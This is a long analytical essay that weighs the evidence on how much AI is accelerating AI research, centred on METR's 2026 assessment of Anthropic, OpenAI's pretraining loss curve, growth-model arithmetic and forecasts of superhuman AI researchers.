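The earliest evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from researchers' own estimates. In late 2024, four researchers at frontier AI companies put the speedup for their company as a whole at between 1.1 and 1.2 times. A trial that METR ran in early 2025 showed that such estimates can be unreliable. Experienced open-source developers worked on real coding tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually slowed them down by about 20%.

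That result is weak evidence about the speedup today, because the trial used AI systems that are now several generations old and the developers had little practice with them. METR announced newer data in February 2026, but it could no longer cleanly repeat the randomised trial, which is the most trustworthy method. According to Kwa, developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR had to use a survey instead, in which engineers and researchers estimated that AI sped them up by a factor of around 2.

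### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own work

Anthropic published internal figures in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, it succeeded 76% of the time in May, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

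Making this one step 52 times as fast doesn't make research as a whole 52 times as fast. The company has presumably also optimised its real training code far more heavily than the test code. The eightfold rise in code per person is closer to a measure of output, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa tried to estimate how much wordier code inflates the figure. In the 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use it. If AI-written code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as wordy, which is in the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4. Kwa also allows for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code, and gets a labour uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent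 growth, though, because AI was already writing most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. By Redwood Research's formula, that makes software progress about 1.65 times as fast.

Staff give much higher figures. LessWrong forum user Wunan relayed an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users in which the median answer was 2 and the mean was more than 3. By March 2026, the median in an Anthropic survey was 4. Cotra reports that by autumn, employees were informally saying that internal models gave them an uplift of about 12.

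These answers came from different people asked different questions, so they should not be read as points on one curve. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR concluded that the report's staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk. METR noted that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was problematic, and that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff had a serial labour uplift of 4. Still, both the survey answers and the code figures suggest that staff find each generation of models considerably more useful than the last.

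OpenAI published its own measurements in September 2026. Its agents worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the company also tracked how many experiments each researcher ran. But people had to intervene in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and OpenAI cautioned that overall progress lagged behind these metrics.

The lag is about what the growth models would predict. Even if an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI would have only 4.1 times as much labour, and the increase would come from extra workers, not faster ones. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 for extra workers, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. Supervising the agents would reduce this speedup, while any work they do faster or better than people would increase it.

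This labour is also becoming expensive. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used one of OpenAI's graphs to estimate that by mid-August the heaviest-spending tenth of researchers each used at least $7,500 worth of AI output a day, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days, that is nearly $1.9 million per person. If the graph uses customer prices, as dprkay assumes, OpenAI's actual cost may be a tenth of this, but even then spending could double only a few more times before it became hard to sustain.

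Anthropic has also estimated how much AI speeds up its progress as a whole, and its figures are far below those its staff report for themselves. In April 2026 it said that AI was well short of doubling the pace and helped mostly with engineering, not research judgement. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August the company considered its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident than before because models were approaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speedup factor of 1.5 or more, and the documentation for a Haiku model gave about 1.7.

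### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, with separate figures for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

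The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Indices of this kind assume that every model has some ability θ and every test question some difficulty b, and that the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all these numbers to the test results at once puts models that took different tests on a single scale. The index can therefore go on rising after models have mastered the older tests, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

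METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From METR's graph, dprkay reads the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period. Accounts of the finding often shorten that earlier period. Cotra compares the latest year with the previous twelve months, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* for the Associated Press, compare Anthropic's pace with that of a year ago.

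The estimate depends on the choice of models and curves. METR tried other reasonable choices, and dprkay refitted the published graph to allow for a sudden jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range over alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
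| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and a steeper line after it | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same, with the steeper line starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's overall estimate was about 2, and it said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

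Mowshowitz points out that someone with data on only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then continued at the same rate as before. Data from unreleased internal models rule that out, but they are still consistent with a jump combined with a smaller change in slope. For this reason, dprkay suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. METR's evaluators do not seem to have been looking for a dramatic finding. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

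The doubled pace measures capability growth, not the progress multiplier, so METR still had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and other factors for about 0.2. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up, so larger training runs can't explain the change. It also concluded that other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, and described its estimate of AI's share as substantially uncertain.

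Anthropic's researchers disagree about the cause. Of the eleven whom METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that took up METR's findings in November 2026, suggests a more specific alternative: Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same change in training that sped up OpenAI about a year earlier. In 2024, companies learned to train models to reason at length through large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI did so first, and its scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast, while Anthropic's kept rising at their earlier rate. Anthropic's scores then sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing the research, since the agents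 of 2024 were too weak for that. Each company's scores have sped up once and then followed a roughly straight line.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this account. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted the results of later models from those of earlier ones. Three of the measures had accelerated. Overall, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving 2 to 3 times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

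Epoch AI also tried fitting a hyperbola, the shape of growth in the strongest forecasts. Several accelerating curves fitted each individual measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. Capability data up to April 2026 were therefore not enough to distinguish a lasting feedback loop from a single improvement in method.

Nostalgebraist's explanation fits Anthropic's public scores, and METR's finding about compute does not exclude it, because a company can devote a larger share of its training compute to reinforcement learning while the total grows at the usual rate. But METR saw how much compute went into each kind of training, so it could consider this possibility, and it still concluded that AI was the larger cause of the acceleration now under way. The explanation also works better for late 2025, when METR agrees that other factors mattered, than for the following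 autumn, by which time Anthropic's staff were producing more than three times as much code per person as at the end of 2025. That increase makes it hard to believe that AI contributed nothing, but it doesn't establish whether AI's share of the acceleration was 80% or 40%.

METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of the speedup therefore comes from people working with AI. Cotra infers from the doubled pace that the labour uplift must be about tenfold, but this requires several further assumptions.

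METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. In the public data, dprkay sees at least two things that can't keep growing as they have: the cost of AI output per researcher, and the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning, which may already be too large to double again.

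### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR was allowed to disclose that it had done so. METR reported that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public can check the fit to the capability index, but not the argument that AI caused most of the acceleration.

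Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude, mostly to analyse data. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

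*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 for the speedup, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be scientifically meaningful.

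Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. It counts AI as having dramatically accelerated progress if capabilities are advancing, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might reach this point imminently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already reached the factor of 2.

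### Tasks that call for judgement

The capability index covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far progress on these carries over to other work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on some of the harder cases. METR had long rated models by time horizon, the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier trend as a doubling every four months. For the update, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

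Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own staff's job, and the staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results bear on the sceptics' argument that AI is automating the tasks that are easy to check and leaving the rest. Designing an evaluation is real AI research, and the models' complete failure at it fits METR's finding that AI can't yet contribute to the most important work on its own. However, there were only two tasks, and the specialists who judged the evaluations had standards that a junior colleague might not meet either. The models were also public ones, which are weaker than those Anthropic's researchers use internally. Together with the assessment, the results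 suggest that a company can double its pace while AI is still poor at an important part of the job.

### Why loss falling seven times as fast is not a sevenfold speedup

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This measure of progress doesn't depend on choosing tasks. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of a text, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

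OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. With so few models, the ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of 4 to 10.

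The speed at which loss falls is not a measure of research speed. A common approximation for how loss depends on effective compute, C, is

loss = E + a × C^(−α),

where E is a floor that no model can get below, because some of any text is unpredictable, and a and α are constants. It follows that

rate at which loss falls = α × (loss − E) × (growth rate of C).

Suppose a company's better algorithms triple its effective compute every year while the size of its training runs stays the same. If the company then makes its runs ten times as large within six months, and its algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the loss falls about five times as fast during those months even though research has not sped up.

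The formula can also hide a speedup. As loss approaches the floor, the same growth in effective compute produces a smaller drop, so a constant rate of progress should look like a slowdown. The steeper fall is therefore more remarkable, and effective compute for pretraining may have grown by even more than the ratio of 7 suggests. Nobody knows where the floor is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists this among the problems with the measure.

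Better algorithms are one possible explanation for the break. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Tenobrus, a commentator he identifies as a member of METR, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it. AI could have helped find these gains. But according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki expects a burst of AI-assisted discoveries in training methods as early as 2027, so he does not seem to regard the 2026 fall as that burst.

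gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, it finished a model called Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, which leaves time for the company to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of improvements that people had already found, and then train on the chips it had accumulated. The author presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as an established fact.

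A backlog alone could produce a break of this size. Suppose a company's research would lower loss at a constant pace for four years, but 2 years' worth of the progress made in the first 3.25 years doesn't reach a finished model until the last nine months. The loss curve would show 1.25 years of progress in the first period and 2.75 years of progress in the last nine months, so loss would fall about 9.5 times as fast at the end without any change in the speed of research.

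*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) draws from the data the more modest conclusion that companies can still make large gains from pretraining. The data clearly support this, but they don't show who or what produced those gains, or when.

### A second loss curve and the indices without a break

Anthropic's data provide a partial test of the backlog explanation. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to Pachocki. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

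We would expect this if progress had accelerated at both companies and OpenAI's acceleration looked larger because it was also catching up. AI might not have caused the shared acceleration, since both companies could have enlarged their training runs, although METR's finding about Anthropic's compute makes that less likely at Anthropic. The two companies also measured loss on different data, so subtracting one curve from the other would not give the size of the catch-up.

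Loss also misses a large part of progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability, including on the Epoch index, with almost no change in loss. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. The loss curve is therefore flat before 2026 partly because progress came from methods that barely change loss, such as reinforcement learning. Measuring 2026 against that period makes the acceleration look larger than it was.

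It is also puzzling that capability did not jump when loss suddenly improved. In a research note of 5 December, METR observed that neither the Epoch index nor its own METR Capability Index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. If better prediction makes models more intelligent, some break should be visible. METR suggests that models also differ in how much they gain from using many output tokens to work through a problem. Benchmarks allow models to do this, so a company can raise its scores by improving this skill while loss barely changes. On this account, gains from longer reasoning kept the indices rising while loss was flat, and better pretraining accounted for more of the rise in 2026.

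METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a type of publication it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. The hypothesis fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, which improved greatly through reasoning alone. It would also mean that OpenAI's overall progress was much steadier than its loss curve. A true sevenfold speedup in research should have been visible in the capability indices despite their noise, but METR found no matching break in either.

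## What a twofold speedup says about much larger ones

METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to, mostly because of AI. That is far less than a speedup of 25 times, let alone 2,000. But as Cotra argued the day after the assessment came out, AI can have a much larger effect on the people doing the research than on overall progress, and a factor that has risen this quickly may keep rising.

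### From a doubling to a factor of ten

Cotra works backwards from capability to labour. She measures capability by effective compute, so growth in training compute and growth in software efficiency add up. Since training compute did not speed up, software has to account for the whole increase. Suppose software used to supply two thirds of the growth. If software progress becomes x times as fast and the total doubles, then

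(2/3)x + 1/3 = 2,

and x is 2.5. If software used to supply only half of the growth, x is 3. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, but works with 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Each row after the first changes only one of the first row's assumptions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive the factor of 1.7 from METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused only 40%, the factor would be about 1.36.

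| Assumption | Software speedup | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles overall progress, software was two thirds of growth, labour has a weight of 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Software was half of growth | 3 | 9 |
| AI makes overall progress 3 times as fast | 4 | 16 |
| AI makes it 1.7 times as fast | 2.05 | 4.2 |
| AI makes it 1.36 times as fast | 1.54 | 2.4 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
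| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Experiment compute is at twice its trend level | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The last row is an objection from Tadepalli (2026) in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had earlier written an explainer that largely agreed with METR. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. By Redwood Research's formula, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. Tadepalli thinks it would be crazy for a company to see its researchers become far more productive and not give them more chips, so he expects experiment compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI labour does. He infers this from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for what Anthropic did.

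Cotra's final step raises the uplift to about 10, because ideas have become harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power offset this. At the new pace, Anthropic uses up ideas sooner, but its human workforce grows no faster, so AI has to make up the difference.

This correction could be much larger than hers. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research inputs and software efficiency had both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that each further year of progress takes three times the effort. After three months at 2.5 times the old pace, a company is four and a half months ahead of schedule and needs about 1.5 times the research effort to maintain any given speed. If labour has to supply all of that increase, the uplift needed rises from 6.3 to 14, and after six months it reaches 32. So either the acceleration was very recent, or ideas get harder to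 find more slowly than this, or AI caused less of the speedup.

### Comparing ten with what staff report

Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 12, which Cotra says matches her estimate "surprisingly well". The match only weakly supports her estimate, since reasonable changes to her assumptions give anything from 2 to more than 20. The employees' figure is also rough. According to Tadepalli, it comes from informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji reactions to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

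Tadepalli had at first used an uplift of 7 to explain an AI-driven speedup of about 1.6. He changed his mind after working out what else an uplift that large would imply. If AI made each researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either claim.

OpenAI asked its own researchers this kind of question. By Tadepalli's reading, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates from this a labour uplift of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful research tool, so the answers don't measure its contribution, and they come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be a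 little higher than 1.3.

He also describes how an honest person could overestimate the speedup. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours with AI, and he thinks it would otherwise have taken a full working week. He would have been tempted to report that fivefold speedup for all of his work, although it came from a single burst.

### The extrapolation to superintelligence

According to the subtitle of Cotra's essay, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) describes this compounding as a twofold speedup this year that could soon become fourfold, then eightfold.

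A single measurement of a twofold speedup is compatible with very different amounts of progress over the next year, depending on whether and how soon the pace doubles again. If the pace stays at double, the next twelve months bring two years of progress at the old rate. If it doubles once a year, they bring 2.9 years, and if it doubles every four months, 6.7 years.

Lifland and colleagues tried several extrapolations. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, they get a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. If staff's self-reported uplift grows exponentially, they get mid-2028. They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 now range from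 35% to 65%.

The February date warrants caution because the filter keeps only a small and extreme set of simulations. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong but had not settled on an explanation when they published.

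Cotra's extrapolation is naive mostly because it assumes that acceleration compounds. For that to happen, AI has to be the main cause of the doubling, each further gain in capability has to add enough labour to outweigh harder ideas and scarce experiments, and AI has to learn the parts of research it still does badly. Her own argument that ideas get harder to find implies that the labour uplift must keep growing just to hold the pace at double. If effort has to triple for each year of progress, another year at the doubled pace would take 27 times today's labour uplift.

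Tadepalli adds that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI will automate it. They doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in every field, because they expect it to require data from outside AI research.

*AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post by ronbodkin (2026), quantifies a related doubt. It uses a variant of the AI Futures Model with two kinds of research taste. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at large scale, which a company can check by running the large experiment. The second is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at the second skill a sixth as fast as at the first, the model predicts AI that surpasses top experts in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if it improves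 at both equally fast. Both rates are assumptions, so the model shows only that the forecast can shift by twenty months depending on a quantity nobody has measured.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had argued in September that automating tasks need not speed up progress at all. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. METR's finding is evidence that AI research has benefited more than the software example would suggest. It doesn't rule out a lasting human bottleneck, because people still directed the research that sped up.

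Google DeepMind's return to the frontier is another reason to doubt that AI uplift now determines which lab leads. Tadepalli notes that DeepMind's public Gemini models have caught up with their rivals, although its published figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. He acknowledges that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

Despite these disagreements, forecasters are closer together than one might expect. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, who led the Stockfish study, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

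### Which parts of the loop look stronger

A short forecast for full automation is a different thing from a forecast that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, revised his views on both. He updated strongly towards early automation, since AI already helps more than he had realised and is improving faster. On an intelligence explosion he updated only moderately, after going through the feedback loop in three stages:

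capability → research labour → total research effort → capability

The biggest change was in how much labour each gain in capability supplies, a stage he now considers much stronger than he used to. Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of progress, while quality-adjusted research labour rose much more than he would have expected from that gain.

He changed his view only slightly on whether extra labour raises total research effort. The most extreme bottleneck view is that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The evidence counts against this, because progress roughly doubled when labour sped up, even though the growth of training compute did not.

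Under the production function from the discussion of experiments, this excludes little else. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so AI could not have made software progress 2.5 times as fast while experiment compute stayed on trend. With σ at 0.7, the ceiling is about 5, and reaching 2.5 takes a labour uplift of 11.6, compared with 6.3 if σ is 1 and there is no ceiling. The uplift of 12 that staff report fits a ceiling of 5 at least as well as no ceiling. A bottleneck that only makes labour less productive at a speedup of 2.5 can therefore still stop progress from accelerating at higher speedups.

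Davidson finds such moderate views more plausible than the extreme one anyway. He also notes that some algorithms become useful only at larger scales of training. Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout the period METR studied, so the doubling can't show how fast software would improve on a fixed stock of chips. METR found no bottleneck for the coming year, but Davidson gives this only a little weight because METR was not confident and its analysis isn't public.

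In the remaining stage, research effort produces capability. Davidson thinks a given amount of effort now produces a bit more capability than before, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from progress getting easier. An earlier version of the essay gave advances in reinforcement learning as an example.

If AI did not supply much extra labour, the natural alternative explanation for the doubling of progress is that research effort now produces more than it used to. A smaller update on labour therefore means a larger update on the returns to effort, and either way some part of the loop looks stronger. Davidson makes an exception for the case where hiring or experiment compute also sped up a lot. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute did, and if he is right, the case for updating on any stage is weaker.

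In the version he posted on 12 November, Davidson said that the doubling "rules out" bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. On 18 November he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme of them. He still thought that the evidence favours accelerating progress but isn't overwhelming, and that it could go either way. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model of his that reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

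### What a short record cannot show

Better measurements of the past year would not settle the matter either. In the usual growth equation, the rate of progress is a fixed power of A, the quality of AI software, so anyone who learns the exponent over one stretch knows the rest of the curve. Ord drops this assumption and lets the rate be any function f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the total time to infinity is

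t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from today's A to infinity.

Growth approaches a vertical asymptote only if this total time is finite. Any stretch that people have measured adds a finite amount of time, so whether the total is finite depends entirely on the part of the curve that nobody has measured. Growth could speed up or slow down enough there to change the outcome, however fast or slow it has been so far.

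In Ord's example, A grows by 10%, 20% and then 30% in successive months. If the pattern continues, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After a year it is about 1,300 times its starting value and growing by 120% a month, but it never becomes infinite. If the second rate had been 15% instead, the three rates would exactly fit a hyperbola that goes to infinity one month after the last of them. Real capability data are far too noisy to distinguish between these two cases.

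Measuring the exponent directly has the same problem. If f(A) is A × log(A), growth is a double exponential and has no asymptote, but the exponent measured around A = 100 would be about 1.2, which implies hyperbolic growth in the usual equation. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

What the trend shows also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in strength. Anthropic's capability index is constructed similarly. METR's main result, a straight line that became a steeper straight line, is therefore what one would see if capability had been growing exponentially, then switched to a faster exponential rate and stayed at that rate.

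A simple model shows how much room this leaves. Let S be the pace of AI progress relative to a year ago, and let C be the highest pace that bottlenecks allow:

dS/dt = kS²(1 − S/C)

Without a cap, the term in brackets disappears and S follows a hyperbola. Each row uses the value of k that makes the pace double over the past year.

| Model | A year ago | Six months ago | Today | In six months | In a year | In two years |
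|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at 5 | 1 | 1.36 | 2 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Capped at 50 | 1 | 1.34 | 2 | 3.9 | 22 | 50 |
| Uncapped | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4.0 | infinite | – |

The three histories differ by at most 0.03, far less than the width of METR's range for the speedup, which runs from 1.3 to 3. Even six months from now, the model capped at 50 would be almost impossible to distinguish from the one with no cap. The doubling also fits a single jump to a pace of 2 with no further acceleration. Linch points out that even if the pace stays at 2, reasonable extrapolations reach superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029.

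## What evidence would settle the question

To learn sooner whether the speedup stops at a factor of 50 or keeps going, researchers have to test its causes, because another six months of capability scores would not distinguish the two. They need to know how much progress depends on experiments, how much more a better researcher gets out of the same chips, and how short one round of AI improving AI can become. Some of this requires new experiments, but AI companies already have many of the other measurements.

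### Experiments with compute and data

Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r from historical data, think forecasters have already learned most of what they can from such data. They would rather run experiments, changing one input and holding the rest fixed.

One of their proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each improves the software. Randomizing matters because companies presumably give more chips to people with promising ideas, so in ordinary records the effect of the chips is mixed with the effect of the ideas.

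Cutting compute budgets is also a cheap way to simulate a large increase in AI labour. A researcher with a hundredth of the usual chips has the same ratio of labour to compute as a company with a hundred times the labour and no new chips. Under the production function with equal weights for labour and compute, that researcher would produce 10% of the usual output if σ is 1, 5% if σ is 0.8 and 2% if σ is 0.5. A result near 10% would be evidence for very large speedups, and one near 2% would be evidence against them.

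The trouble is that research output varies so much from person to person. A standard rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²,

where s is the spread of output within a group and d is the difference the experiment has to detect, both in natural logarithms. Suppose s is 1, so that a typical researcher is within a factor of 2.7 of the average. Then it takes about 40 people on normal budgets and 40 on reduced ones to tell a σ of 1 from a σ of 0.8. Telling 1 from 0.9 takes about 190 in each group, and that difference matters, because a 250-fold increase in research effort requires a σ above 0.89.

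Even this is optimistic, because nobody knows the weight of compute either. A researcher with a hundredth of the usual chips would produce about 5% of the usual output if σ is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, but also if σ is 0.8 and the weights are equal. Adding a group with a tenth of the chips could distinguish the two cases, since output would be 22% of the usual in the first and 27% in the second, but would need more than 300 people. AI agents would be much cheaper to test, though the result would describe today's agents. People used to plentiful chips would also need time to adapt, so a short trial could exaggerate how much they depend on compute.

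Ho and Whitfill also propose scaling studies, which test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Such studies can detect advantages that grow with scale, as in the comparison of transformers with LSTMs by Gundlach and colleagues. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

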